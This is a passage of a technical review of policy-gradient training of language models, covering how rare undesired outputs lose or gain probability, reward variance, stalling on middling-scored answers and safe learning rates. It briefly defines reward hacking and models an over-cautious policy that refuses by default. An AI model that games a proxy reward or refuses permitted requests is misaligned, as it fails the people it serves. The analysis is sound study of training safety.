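This is the replicator equation from biology, in which a type's share of a population grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) derives it for the natural gradient in a simple choice among several options, with extra terms for sampling noise. The optimal policy follows the same equation as the KL penalty weakens, so natural-gradient training for time $t$ produces exactly the tilted policy with $\beta=1/t$. In the two-output model, the odds of failure fall as $e^{-t}$.

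The table gives the training time that each rule needs in the two-output model, at the same nominal step size.

| Fall in $p$ | Plain policy gradient | Standardised advantages, very large groups | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 1% | 47 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 452 | 22 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 4,502 | 68 | 2.3 |
| 1 in a thousand to 1 in a million | 500,000 | 970 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in a billion | 500 million | 30,600 | 6.9 |

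The comparison makes the faster rules look better than they are because it doesn't adjust for step size. When $p$ is one in a million, standardising multiplies every advantage by a thousand, so a plain gradient with a thousand times the learning rate would do the same on this one prompt. But real training uses one learning rate for all prompts, so raising it would increase the step on every prompt, while standardising does so only where rewards hardly vary.

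Hennes and colleagues show how the extra factor $\pi(y)$ slows learning in a coin game. A player scores 1 for matching the opponent's coin and $-1$ for failing to match it or for forfeiting the round. The opponent shows heads for the first 40 of 100 rounds and tails after that. By round 40, a softmax policy gradient had made tails improbable, so it was slow to raise the logit for tails when tails began to win. The logit for forfeiting also hardly fell after the switch, because forfeiting was by then improbable and only slightly worse than the average. Hedge, an algorithm without the extra factor, adapted much faster. These updates used the exact reward of every option in every round, so sampling did not cause the slowness.

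### What sampling changes

In practice, training updates the policy using only the outputs it samples. In REINFORCE with one sample per step, sampling output $y$ changes its logit by the learning rate times $A(y)(1-\pi(y))$. As *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) points out, the factor $1-\pi(y)$ makes the change larger for rarer outputs. For a rare failure, this factor is close to 1, so the logit changes by almost the full learning rate times $A(y)$ when the policy produces it. The smooth decline under gradient flow is an average over long stretches with almost no change and occasional abrupt changes.

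In the two-output model with a learning rate of 0.1, each failure that the policy draws lowers $p$ by about 18%. Drawing the good output barely changes $p$, because that output's advantage is only $p$. Lowering $p$ from one in a thousand to one in a million takes about 35 failures, spread over about five million samples. The last tenfold reduction takes about 12 of those failures and 4.5 million of the samples.

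The usual practice of drawing a group of outputs per prompt doesn't remove this limit. If $p=0.01\%$ and a group has 16 samples, the chance that it contains a failure is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{16}\approx0.16\%,$$

or about one group in 625. In the two-output model, the other 624 contain only good outputs with equal rewards, so every advantage is zero and nothing changes. In practice, developers go through their prompts only a few times. Six passes with 16 samples each would give a chance of less than 1% of ever drawing the failure on a given prompt.

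Zhao and colleagues describe two indirect ways the probability of an output can fall even if that output is never drawn. Training can raise the probability of other outputs, which leaves less for this one, or it can lower the probability of similar outputs and generalise to this one. The second can't happen in a tabular model. The first depends on the shared term, which affects rare failures and rare good answers alike.

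Standardising also loses most of its benefit when groups are small. The figure of 970 is based on groups large enough to estimate the true spread of rewards, which for a one-in-a-million failure means many millions of samples. A group of 16 with a single failure always has a standard deviation of about 0.24, however small $p$ is. Dividing by it makes the push about four times as large, but groups without a failure still contribute nothing. $p$ then falls as $1/t$ again, and takes about 130,000 units of time to go from one in a thousand to one in a million.

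The natural gradient has a worse problem, because an algorithm that updates only the outputs it draws has to divide each update by the output's probability to move each logit at the rate $A(y)$ on average. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) explains that this division cancels against the factor $\pi(y)$ in a plain policy gradient. It doesn't cancel in the replicator-type update, so the updates vary more. For a one-in-a-million failure, the policy would get no direct update for about a million samples and then one a million times the normal size. At a learning rate of 0.1, the 6.9 units in the table amount to 69 steps. With one sample per step and $p$ at or below one in a thousand, the chance of drawing any failure in those steps is under 7%.

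Exact natural gradients are impractical for language models because computing them requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the network (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*).

### Reward variance

The two-output model is an example of a general result about real networks. The reward variance on a prompt is the average squared distance between an output's reward and the policy's average reward, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[(r(y)-V)^2]$. It is high if outputs that the policy often produces get clearly different scores. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for any model that picks tokens through a softmax, with rewards between $-1$ and 1,

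$$\|\nabla_\theta V\|\le6\,L\,\gamma\,\mathrm{SD}^{2/3}.$$

Here SD is the standard deviation of the reward, $L$ is the output length in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits can respond to a change in the parameters. If nearly all the probability lies on outputs with nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, whether that reward is high or low.

In the two-output model the variance is $p(1-p)$, so for small $p$ the last factor in the bound is about $p^{1/3}$, which shrinks tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, as $p$ goes from one in a thousand to one in a million. The actual gradient in that model has length $\sqrt2\,p(1-p)$ and shrinks a thousandfold over the same range. The theorem therefore proves only a mild slowdown, but it applies to real architectures, whereas the much stronger slowdown follows from the tabular model.

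Optimisers that rescale gradients don't solve the problem. Adam, the usual choice, rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts with almost no reward variance still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. Razin and colleagues confirmed this in 2023 in experiments that used Adam. In three of their seven text-generation datasets, a considerable number of prompts had near-zero reward variance and a poor average reward, and reinforcement learning improved the rewards of these prompts much less than those of others. The model's outputs for these prompts were almost always mediocre, whereas a rare failure is an occasional bad output, but progress is slow in both cases because nearly every sample gets the same score.

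In their 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues used the bound on the gradient to derive a bound on training time. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power $-1/3$, where the variance is measured under the initial policy and averaged over the training prompts. They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, an openly available language model, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained the model with seven rewards, all normalised to the same scale. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation between the initial reward variance and the gain in the reward used for training was 0.98. One of the seven rewards ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave them similar scores, with a variance of 0.11 compared with 0.63 for the most spread-out reward model. Training with this reward raised the true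 reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate reward models.

Training can therefore be slow to remove a failure even when the reward model always ranks it last, if the gap in score is small. But the experiment measured average reward, and the theorem concerns a gain of fixed size. Removing a failure with a probability of one in a million raises the average reward by at most a millionth of the reward gap, so neither result directly shows how fast $p$ falls.

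High reward variance doesn't guarantee a fast fall, because the variance may come mostly from differences among acceptable answers. Suppose the scores of acceptable answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a failure with a probability of one in ten thousand scores 1 point below their average. The acceptable answers contribute 0.01 to the variance and the failure contributes 0.0001. The gradient can then be large, but nearly all of it shifts probability towards the better acceptable answers. Standardising multiplies every advantage by about ten, and this factor doesn't grow as the failure gets rarer.

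### The fall measured exactly in a small model

In the DistilGPT2 experiment of Zhao and colleagues, outputs have at most two tokens, so $p$ can be computed exactly throughout training. One run of the model gives the probability that the first token is one of the 19 undesired tokens. For each of the roughly 50,000 other possible first tokens, another run gives the probability that the second token is undesired. Multiplying each of these second-token probabilities by the probability of its first token, then adding the results to the probability from the first run, gives $p$.

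The main runs had no KL penalty. Each step used a batch of 500 sampled outputs and the Adam optimiser at a constant learning rate. The standard methods were RLOO and a version of PPO that takes one pass over each batch. RePULSe trained a second model to find low-scoring outputs. Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples. RePULSe split its samples between two models, so it made only half as many updates to the policy.

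RLOO and PPO reduced $p$ quickly at the start of training but hardly at all after that. With RePULSe, $p$ kept falling throughout, although the average reward was nearly the same for all methods. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 or 1 made essentially no difference to these results.

The $1/(2t)$ law looks like a steep fall followed by a near-plateau when $p$ is plotted on a logarithmic scale, as Zhao and colleagues did. The batch size of 500 is also consistent with the sampling argument. Only about 5% of batches would contain an undesired output when $p$ is one in ten thousand, and only 0.5% when $p$ is one in a hundred thousand.

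The matching shape doesn't prove that scarce samples caused the plateau. By the end of training, the policy mostly wrote things like "member member" and "contributor contributor", which got high scores from the toxicity classifier that served as the reward. When nearly all samples are alike, so are their rewards, and the gradient becomes small for both good and bad outputs. RePULSe also adds a loss term and a second source of samples to ordinary training, so Zhao and colleagues included a comparison method that kept the extra term but drew its samples from the policy itself. RePULSe reached a much lower $p$ than the comparison methods, which suggests that seeking out the rare outputs accounted for much of the reduction.

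## Can an undesired output become more likely even though it scores poorly?

An undesired output can become more likely even if the reward is correct and training follows the exact gradient. When a common poor answer loses probability, that probability moves to other answers, and one of them may also score below average. A larger rise is possible when an undesired output gets a middling score, because the policy can put nearly all its probability on that output before shifting it to a better one.

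### A below-average answer that gains probability

Suppose a tabular softmax policy chooses among three answers to a prompt: an off-topic one with probability 0.6 and reward 0, an insulting one with probability 0.1 and reward 0.1, and a good one with probability 0.3 and reward 1. Only the insulting answer counts as undesired. The average reward is $0.6\times0+0.1\times0.1+0.3\times1=0.31$.

| Answer | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Speed of its logit | Speed of its log-probability |
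|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | 0 | 0.6 | −0.31 | −0.186 | −0.134 |
| Insulting | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.21 | −0.021 | **+0.031** |
| Good | 1 | 0.3 | +0.69 | +0.207 | +0.259 |

The insulting answer scores 0.21 below average, so its logit falls. To get the speed of its log-probability, subtract the shared term, the weighted average speed of all the logits:

$$0.6\times(-0.186)+0.1\times(-0.021)+0.3\times0.207=-0.0516.$$

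The result is $-0.021+0.0516\approx+0.031$. An output gains probability whenever its logit rises faster, or falls more slowly, than this average. Here the off-topic answer is common and scores badly, so it lowers the average faster than the insulting answer's logit falls.

In a numerical integration of the equations, the insulting answer's probability rises slightly and briefly, peaking at about 10.1% after 0.7 units of training time. It then declines because the good answer's rising logit increases the average reward.

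The two poor answers together still lose, at a rate of about 0.078 per unit of time. This holds for any tabular softmax policy. Let $P$ be the total probability of all the outputs that currently score below average. Summing the equation for each of them gives

$$\frac{dP}{dt}=(1-P)\sum_{\text{below}}\pi(y)^2A(y)-P\sum_{\text{others}}\pi(y)^2A(y).$$

The sum over below-average outputs is negative and the sum over the others is zero or positive, so $P$ falls. If the undesired set $B$ contained every below-average output, its probability would fall too. But $B$ usually contains only some of them, because many poor answers are harmless, and probability can move from the harmless ones to the harmful ones.

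The insulting answer's probability rises because of the factor $\pi(y)$ in the ordinary policy gradient, not because of the optimum. Under the natural gradient, its log-probability would fall at a rate of 0.21 from the start.

### Larger rises for rare outputs

Suppose someone asks an over-cautious model which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The model gives the same stock refusal 99% of the time, which gets a reward of 0. It gives a helpful safety warning 1% of the time, in one of a million equally likely wordings, each with a reward of 1. Once in a million times, it writes a recipe for chlorine gas, which gets a reward of −1.

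The recipe and each wording of the warning are so rare that training barely changes their logits. Training mainly lowers the refusal's logit, and the softmax then raises the probability of every other output by about the same factor. After about 120 units, the refusal's probability has fallen to 10%, and the recipe is about 90 times as likely as at the start.

The result depends on how many wordings share the probability of a good answer. If the warning had only one wording, its logit would rise as well and it would gain most of the freed probability. The recipe would peak at five times its starting probability when the warning reached 50%, and would return to one in a million when the warning reached 99%. A network that raises many wordings together should behave more like this single-wording case, though it may also raise the recipe.

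### Overlapping features

Shang and colleagues study a slightly more general model, the linear softmax policy. Each output has a fixed list of numbers, its feature vector $\phi(y)$, and its logit is the inner product $\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle$ with the parameters. The gradient of the average reward is $\sum_z\pi(z)A(z)\phi(z)$, and taking the inner product with $\phi(y)$ gives the speed of a logit:

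$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle=\pi(y)A(y)\|\phi(y)\|^2+\sum_{z\ne y}\pi(z)A(z)\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle.$$

This is their Proposition 1. The first term is the output's own contribution, and the sum is what other outputs contribute through overlapping features. If the feature vectors are orthonormal (each has length 1 and no two overlap), the sum is zero and the equation reduces to the tabular one.

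When the feature vectors of different outputs overlap, even the logit of a poor output can rise. Suppose the insulting and good answers in the first example have feature vectors of length 1 and an inner product of 0.5. The update that raises the good answer's logit then adds about 0.104 to the rate of change of the insulting answer's logit, which now rises. The insulting answer's log-probability increases at a rate of 0.127 instead of 0.031.

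Shang and colleagues nevertheless argue that outputs scoring below the policy's initial average usually don't gain probability. Under gradient flow, the average reward changes at the rate $\|\nabla V\|^2$, so it never falls. An output that starts below average therefore stays below it, and its own contribution to its logit is negative throughout training. The logit can rise only if the effect of features shared with other outputs outweighs this contribution, which mostly requires a low-reward output to have features very similar to those of high-reward ones.

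This rule of thumb is reasonable, but it concerns logits rather than probabilities. The insulting answer and the chlorine recipe both score below the initial average, and without overlap both their logits fall, yet both outputs become more likely. The rule is least reliable for rare outputs, whose own contribution is tiny, and much safer for common outputs with low scores.

### How a middling answer can stall training

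Outputs with middling scores are a bigger problem, because they can gain probability while the best output loses it. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* gives an early example with three options, of which the worst starts at 94%. If the best option starts at 5% and the middle one at 1%, the policy gets close to the optimum within 100 steps. If the best starts at 1% and the middle one at 5%, the policy first moves towards the middle option, and the best one loses probability.

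The main theorem of Shang and colleagues shows how severe this can get. It applies to a best output, a middling output that scores above the policy's initial average, and a set of poor outputs that score below it. In an example that illustrates the proof, the best output has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, the middling output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 91%, and a single poor output has a reward of −1 and a probability of 8%.

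1. The average reward is 0.658, so the best output has an advantage of 0.342 and the middling one only 0.142. But each advantage counts in proportion to the output's probability, so the middling output's logit rises about 38 times as fast.
2. This rise dominates the shared term, which is about 0.107. The best output's own logit rises at only 0.003, so its log-probability falls at about 0.104.
3. The middling output keeps gaining until the average reward has almost reached 0.8. All this time the best output loses probability, even though it has the highest score.
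4. Nearly every sample is now the same middling answer, so the reward variance and the gradient are close to zero. The policy can leave only as fast as the best output, now even rarer than at the start, can grow.

Integrating the equations for this example shows that the probability of the best output falls from 1% to about 0.1% over about 1,450 units of training time. It passes 50% only after about 5,600 units. Without the poor output and the initial drop, going from 1% to 50% with the same reward gap of 0.2 would take 270 units.

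Lowering the middling output's score to −1, with nothing else changed, leaves only the best output with a positive advantage. Its probability therefore rises from the start and passes 50% after about 30 units. Training with this incorrect score is nearly 200 times faster than with the correct one.

Shang and colleagues prove that, with the correct reward, the time needed to get near the best reward is at least a constant times $\pi_0(y_\star)^{-14/13}$, where $\pi_0(y_\star)$ is the best output's starting probability. When the middling output gets the lowest score instead, the time is at most a constant times $\pi_0(y_\star)^{-1}$. Since 14/13 is more than 1, the difference grows without limit as $\pi_0(y_\star)$ shrinks.

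Low initial reward variance can't explain the delay in the example. The slower run, which uses the correct reward, starts with six times the variance of the run with the wrong reward (about 0.24 versus 0.04). The variance collapses only later, as the policy concentrates on the middling output.

A poor output can gain probability here in a second way. It has the lowest score throughout, and its probability first falls from 8% to about 0.01% while the middling output takes over. Once the average reward passes 0.8, the middling output is common but scores below average, and its decline frees probability for other outputs. The poor output's probability then rises about sixfold, to 0.07%, before falling again.

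### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers a single prompt, orthonormal features and gradient flow with exact gradients. Its detailed version also requires the middling output to start with more than 80% of the probability and the best output to start with very little. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best output's starting probability must be below about one in a million.

The constants in the bounds are also weak. With these rewards and a target within 0.1 of the maximum, the best output's initial probability must be below about $10^{-78}$ for the two bounds to prove that the correct reward is slower. A particular wording of a long answer can be that improbable, but all good answers together rarely are. The theorem proves that the delay has no upper limit, but the evidence for realistic starting points comes from simulation.

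Shang and colleagues ran such simulations with the same three reward values. With the correct reward, the policy first concentrated on the middling output and stagnated. When they scored that output −1 instead, the policy moved directly to the best one. The gap between the two cases widened as they lowered the best output's starting probability. They saw similar trends when they estimated the gradients from samples. The effect doesn't require an extreme start, since the policy still stalled in one simulation where the best output began at 5% and the middling one at 50%.

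Sampling can make it harder for a policy to leave a region where suboptimal actions have most of the probability. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) reports that the usual policy gradient estimator needs a "frustratingly large amount of experience" to leave such a region, and that noisy updates can push a policy into one during training.

A different starting policy can avoid this problem. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that if all $K$ outputs start out equally likely, the best output's probability never falls below $1/K$. However, a language model's outputs are never equally likely at the start of fine-tuning.

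Overlap between the features of the best and middling outputs can reverse the conclusion. If the features have a negative inner product, every push towards the middling output makes the best one less likely, so the stall lasts longer, and for some starting policies it never ends. If the inner product is positive, the best output becomes more likely along with the middling one, and the simulated policy reached it without much trouble. When the two are similar enough, giving the middling output a low score is a mistake, because it permanently keeps the best output unlikely. Shang and colleagues prove these results only for particular arrangements of the features, and there is no simple way to determine the corresponding arrangement in a large language model.

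### Undesired outputs with middling scores

If the roles of the two rewards are swapped, so that the proxy reward mistakenly gives a bad output a middling score, training stalls on that output even though the proxy reward ranks the best output first.

For a borderline request, a reward model might give a flat refusal −1, a partly harmful answer 0.8 and a safe, helpful answer 1. If the policy starts with 60% refusals, 35% partly harmful answers and 5% safe answers, the probability of the partly harmful answer in the tabular model passes 90% within about 7 units of training time and peaks at about 98%. The safe answer takes more than 400 units to pass 50%. If the partly harmful answer also scored −1, the safe answer would pass 50% in about 8 units.

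The reward model scores the right answer highest here, so without a KL penalty the optimal policy would always give that answer. But if training stops after 50 units, or even 300, the model still gives a partly harmful answer almost every time. By then the average reward has risen from −0.27 to nearly 0.8 and appears to have converged.

Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by whether they slow down or speed up the growth of the true average reward:

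| Error in the proxy reward | Effect on the true average reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong score, but below the policy's initial average | Usually benign | The output's own contribution to its logit stays negative |
| Wrong score for an output the policy hardly ever produces | Benign over a limited training time | The output has almost no weight in the gradient |
| Low score for a middling output that is likelier than the best one | Can be beneficial | The policy doesn't stall on it |
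| Middling score for a bad output that is likelier than the best one | Can be harmful | The policy stalls on it |
| Score above the best output's for a bad output | Can be harmful | Maximising the proxy favours the bad output, known as reward hacking |

An error is "benign" here if it doesn't harm the average, so a benign error can still make rare failures more likely. For example, an error that raises the probability of an undesired output from one in a million to one in ten thousand would still count as benign.

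Reward models are usually judged by how often they rank the preferred answer first. To test whether the classes matter in practice, Shang and colleagues changed this measure to forgive a wrong ranking if every rejected answer still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared both measures with the gain in true reward, using another reward model as a proxy for true reward. The new measure usually predicted the gain better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. The classes therefore capture only part of what makes a reward model good or bad for training.

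### Partial credit in a language model

In the same paper, Shang and colleagues test stalling more directly on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and appended two instructions that a program can check, such as starting the response with a verb. Within each dataset they built, every prompt had the same pair of instructions. They trained the model with GRPO under two reward schemes. One gave 0.5 for each instruction the answer followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

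Under partial credit, an answer that follows only one of the two instructions gets a middling score. When the model initially followed one instruction noticeably more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing rewards could lead it to learn both, and faster. When the model initially followed the two about equally often, both schemes tended to work well.

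This result, from a real network trained with sampled gradients on many prompts, matches the theory's prediction. But Shang and colleagues caution that the starting probability of following an instruction isn't the only thing that determines how easily a model learns it. For some pairs of instructions with very unequal starting probabilities, the model learned both quickly under partial credit, even where all-or-nothing rewards failed. Overlapping features could explain such cases, though the experiment didn't measure this overlap.

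All-or-nothing rewards also require the model to produce some fully correct answers. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues in which the model almost never answered correctly at the start, and training on partial credit before switching to all-or-nothing rewards did better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout. For a partly harmful answer, the equivalent choice is between scoring it slightly above a refusal and scoring it as a failure. Scoring it as a failure avoids the stall only if the policy already gives safe, helpful answers often enough to learn from them.

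## Which learning rates and starting models keep the probability small?

If training gives every acceptable output a reward of 1 and every undesired output a reward of 0, small steps along the exact gradient can't make undesired outputs more likely. With other rewards, undesired outputs can gain probability, and the available guarantees depend on a low starting probability and a short training time. Estimating the gradient from samples adds a separate risk, because at a high learning rate a single unlucky sample can make the policy converge on an undesired output.

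### When the reward scores only failure

If undesired outputs get reward 0 and all others get reward 1, the average reward is $V=1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of an undesired output. Gradient flow never lowers $V$, so $p$ never rises. This holds for both neural networks and tabular policies. When training on many prompts, the same argument applies to $\bar p$, the average of $p$ over prompts.

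Real training takes separate steps, and a step can overshoot. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the parameters move, where $L$ is the smoothness constant of the objective. One exact step with learning rate $\eta$ then satisfies

$$V_{\text{new}}\ge V+\eta\Big(1-\frac{L\eta}{2}\Big)\|\nabla V\|^2,$$

so $p$ can't rise if $\eta$ is at most $2/L$. For a tabular softmax policy with rewards between 0 and 1, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that $L$ is at most $5/2$ and uses a learning rate of $2/5$, half the limit. Each step then lowers $p$ by at least a fifth of the squared gradient.

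The tabular policy doesn't need this limit on a single prompt. An exact step multiplies each $\pi(y)$ by $e^{\eta\pi(y)A(y)}$ and rescales. This factor is above 1 for outputs that score above average and below 1 for those that score below average, so the average reward can't fall, however large $\eta$ is. A step can overshoot when one parameter affects several outputs or prompts.

For example, suppose a parameter $\theta$ sets how readily a model answers. Half the prompts ask for first aid, where refusing is the failure and has probability $1/(1+e^{\theta})$. The other half ask how to make a poison, where answering is the failure and has probability $1/(1+e^{6-\theta})$. At $\theta=1$ the failure rates are 27% and 0.7%, which average 14%. One exact gradient step with a learning rate of 10 lowers the average to 7.1%. With a learning rate of 100, the step overshoots to $\theta=10.5$, where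 the model answers 99% of the poison requests and the average failure rate is 49%. The smaller step also raises the failure rate on poison requests, from 0.7% to 1.7%, which is possible because the guarantee covers only the average.

The safe learning rate shrinks as the logits become more sensitive to the parameters. For the linear softmax policy, Shang and colleagues prove a smoothness constant of $6F^2$ when rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, where $F$ is the length of the longest feature vector. Doubling $F$ therefore cuts the safe learning rate to a quarter.

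The number of successive choices also matters. *Beyond Stationarity* (Klein, Weissmann and Döring, 2023) studies tabular policies that make $H$ successive choices, and mentions language-model training as an application. Its smoothness constant grows with $H^2$, and its convergence theorem uses a learning rate of $1/(5H^2R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the largest reward for one choice. For 500 tokens and $R^*=1$, that rate is $8 \times 10^{-7}$. A larger rate may still be safe, since the theorem gives only a sufficient condition.

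### How the starting policy affects the speed

With a learning rate of $2/5$, the shortfall from the best reward after $n$ exact steps is at most $5/(c^2n)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the best output reaches during training. The theorem in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* has 1 in place of 5, but its supporting lemma has 5, as does the restatement in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021). For large $n$ and any learning rate up to 1, the shortfall is at least $\Delta^2/(6n)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards.

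In the two-output model starting at even odds, these bounds put $p$ between about $0.17/n$ and $20/n$. The actual value is about $1.25/n$. The bounds therefore establish that $p$ shrinks on the order of $1/n$, but they leave the number of steps needed to reach a given $p$ uncertain by a factor of more than a hundred.

If $m$ acceptable outputs all score 1, they share the probability $1-p$, so the squared gradient is at least $p^2(1-p)^2/m$. Inserting this into the step inequality gives

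$$p_n\le\frac{5m}{(1-p_0)^2\,n}.$$

Lowering $p_0$ from 1% to one in a million hardly changes this bound. The better starting model helps because $p$ starts at one in a million and never rises above it.

Starting from a uniform policy over $K$ outputs guarantees a shortfall of at most $5K^2/n$ after $n$ training steps. This bound is of little use for text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion two-token outputs, and the bound is then uninformative until about $3\times10^{19}$ steps.

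The starting policy matters much more when rewards take intermediate values. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* gives an example with three options, whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best option started at a probability of 1% and the middle one at 5%, the policy took more than 7,000 steps to move away from the middle option. The paper also shows that, with these rewards, the best option's probability never falls below its earlier minimum once that option is at least four times as likely as the worst.

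A long series of choices can be slow even from a uniform start. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a problem with at most three options in each situation. The gradients are exact, and the learning rate is in the range for which earlier work guarantees that the average reward never falls. Training still needs at least

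$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07. Here $|S|$ is the number of situations, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed constants, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, by which each step of delay multiplies a reward. The theorem assumes $\gamma>0.96$, so rewards matter over more than 25 choices, and it requires a very large number of situations.

The difficulty comes from a chain of situations in which the right choice depends on what the policy does later. Learning the right choice in one situation takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed two places earlier in the chain. If one situation takes 1,000 units of time, those two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion, ignoring constants. Li and colleagues designed the chain to be hard, and text generation may not resemble it. But the example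 shows that a uniform start and a safe learning rate don't guarantee fast learning when a policy makes many choices in a row.

Klein and colleagues propose training the last choice first and then working backwards, so that each choice is trained when the later ones are already good. Their bound then grows with the number of choices $H$ as $H^3$ instead of $H^5$.

### How fast an undesired output can rise under any reward

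Now assume only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that the reward may favour undesired outputs. In the tabular model, an output's log-probability changes at the rate $\pi(y)A(y)-\sum_z\pi(z)^2A(z)$. Advantages lie between $-1$ and 1, so neither term can exceed 1 in size. The total rate is therefore at most 2, and summing over $B$ gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}\le2p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_t\le p_0\,e^{2t}.$$

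This bound is very loose. For a failure that starts with a probability of one in a million, the bound reaches 100% after 6.9 units of training time, while the two-output model needs 47 units just to lower $p$ from 10% to 1%.

A tighter bound follows from the shared term, which pushes a rare output up only if common outputs score below average. The push is strongest when one output with reward 0 holds two thirds of the probability and a vast number of outputs with reward 1 share the rest. It then equals $(2/3)^2\times1/3=4/27$, or about 0.148. The undesired outputs' own contribution adds at most $p$, so

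$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p\le\frac{4}{27}+p.$$

The probability of a one-in-a-million failure therefore takes at least 4.7 units of training to double, and after 47 units it is at most about 0.11%. If the failure starts out ten times rarer, training can run about 15.5 units longer before the upper bound reaches the same value. Both bounds also hold for separate exact steps of any size, with $t$ equal to the learning rate times the number of steps.

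Shang and colleagues prove a related result about scoring errors. Suppose two reward functions differ only on a set $Z$ of outputs, by at most $\Delta$, and training starts from the same linear softmax policy under each. If

$$\pi_0(Z)\le\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10F^2T}},$$

then the total variation distance between the two trained policies stays at or below $\epsilon$ up to time $T$. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any set of outputs, so $p$ differs by at most $\epsilon$ as well.

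The proof has four steps:

1. With rewards between $-1$ and 1, no logit moves faster than $2F^2$, so no log-probability moves faster than $4F^2$. The probability of $Z$ therefore grows by a factor of at most $e^{4F^2T}$.
2. At the same parameters, the two gradients differ only because of outputs in $Z$. Each output counts in proportion to its probability, so the difference is at most $2F\Delta\pi(Z)$.
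3. Once the parameters of the two runs differ, the gradients can differ further, by up to $6F^2$ times the distance between the parameters. This can magnify the gap by a factor of up to about $e^{6F^2T}$, which together with the first step gives the exponent 10.
4. The total variation distance between the policies is at most $F$ times the distance between their parameters.

For feature vectors of length 1, $\Delta=2$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the initial probability of $Z$ must be at most $4.5\times10^{-7}$ for $T=1$ and at most $2\times10^{-11}$ for $T=2$. These limits are strict for such short training times, and they still allow the two policies to differ by one percentage point, which is very large for a rare failure. Keeping the policies within one in a million of each other up to $T=1$ would require an initial probability below $4.5\times10^{-11}$.

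The first step of the proof is more useful for rare failures because it bounds the probability of $Z$ itself. At $T=1$, a set with an initial probability of $4.5\times10^{-7}$ can't exceed a probability of $2.5\times10^{-5}$ under either reward.

### How long a rewarded failure takes to become common

These are worst-case bounds, and a rare failure usually takes much longer to become common. If the undesired output in the two-output model instead has a reward of 1 and the other output has 0, the equations are the same as for the fall in $p$, with the sign reversed. The table gives the training time until the undesired output has a probability of one half, with exact gradients and the same nominal step size.

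| Starting probability | Plain policy gradient | Standardised advantages, very large groups | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 506 | 32 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 500,000 | 1,000 | 14 |
| 1 in a billion | 500 million | 32,000 | 21 |

A failure that starts a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times longer to become common under the plain gradient, but only about 7 units of training time longer under the natural gradient. Choosing a starting model that fails less often therefore gives much more protection under the plain gradient.

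The probability also rises abruptly. With the plain gradient, an undesired output that starts at one in a million takes 500,000 units of training to reach 50%, and only the last 54 or so of those units take it from 1% to 50%. For nearly all of the training, an evaluation with a few hundred samples would probably contain no undesired outputs.

### What one sample can do

The larger the learning rate $\eta$, the more a single draw of a rare output changes that output's probability. In REINFORCE, drawing a rare output $y$ changes its own logit by almost $\eta A(y)$ and subtracts $\eta\pi(z)A(y)$ from the logit of every other output $z$. If one other output holds nearly all the probability, the log-odds of $y$ change by almost $2\eta A(y)$.

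For a rare undesired output with an advantage close to 1, a learning rate of 0.1 raises its odds by 22% per draw. A learning rate of 1 multiplies the odds by 7.4, and a learning rate of 7 multiplies them by 1.2 million, so one draw raises a probability of one in a million to more than half.

At a learning rate of 0.1, the undesired output becomes common after being drawn about 70 times in 5.5 million samples, close to the 5 million steps that gradient flow predicts. At a learning rate of 7, it becomes common after about a million samples, almost all of which come before the output is first drawn. A run with 10,000 samples on this prompt has only a 1% chance of drawing the output. At a high learning rate, the output's probability therefore doesn't rise in most runs of this length, but rises suddenly in a few.

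#### Premature commitment

Drawing common outputs can also make training settle on one of them when a better output exists. The sampled version of the natural gradient that Mei and colleagues study adds $\eta r(y)/\pi(y)$ only to the logit of the drawn output. All their rewards are positive, so drawing an output always makes it more likely to be drawn again. They prove that every output, however poor, has a positive chance of ending up with all the probability. Chung and colleagues had already proved this for two options in 2021.

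For example, suppose an undesired output with reward 0.5 and a good one with reward 1 start at even odds, and the learning rate is 1. The probability of drawing the undesired output every time, forever, is

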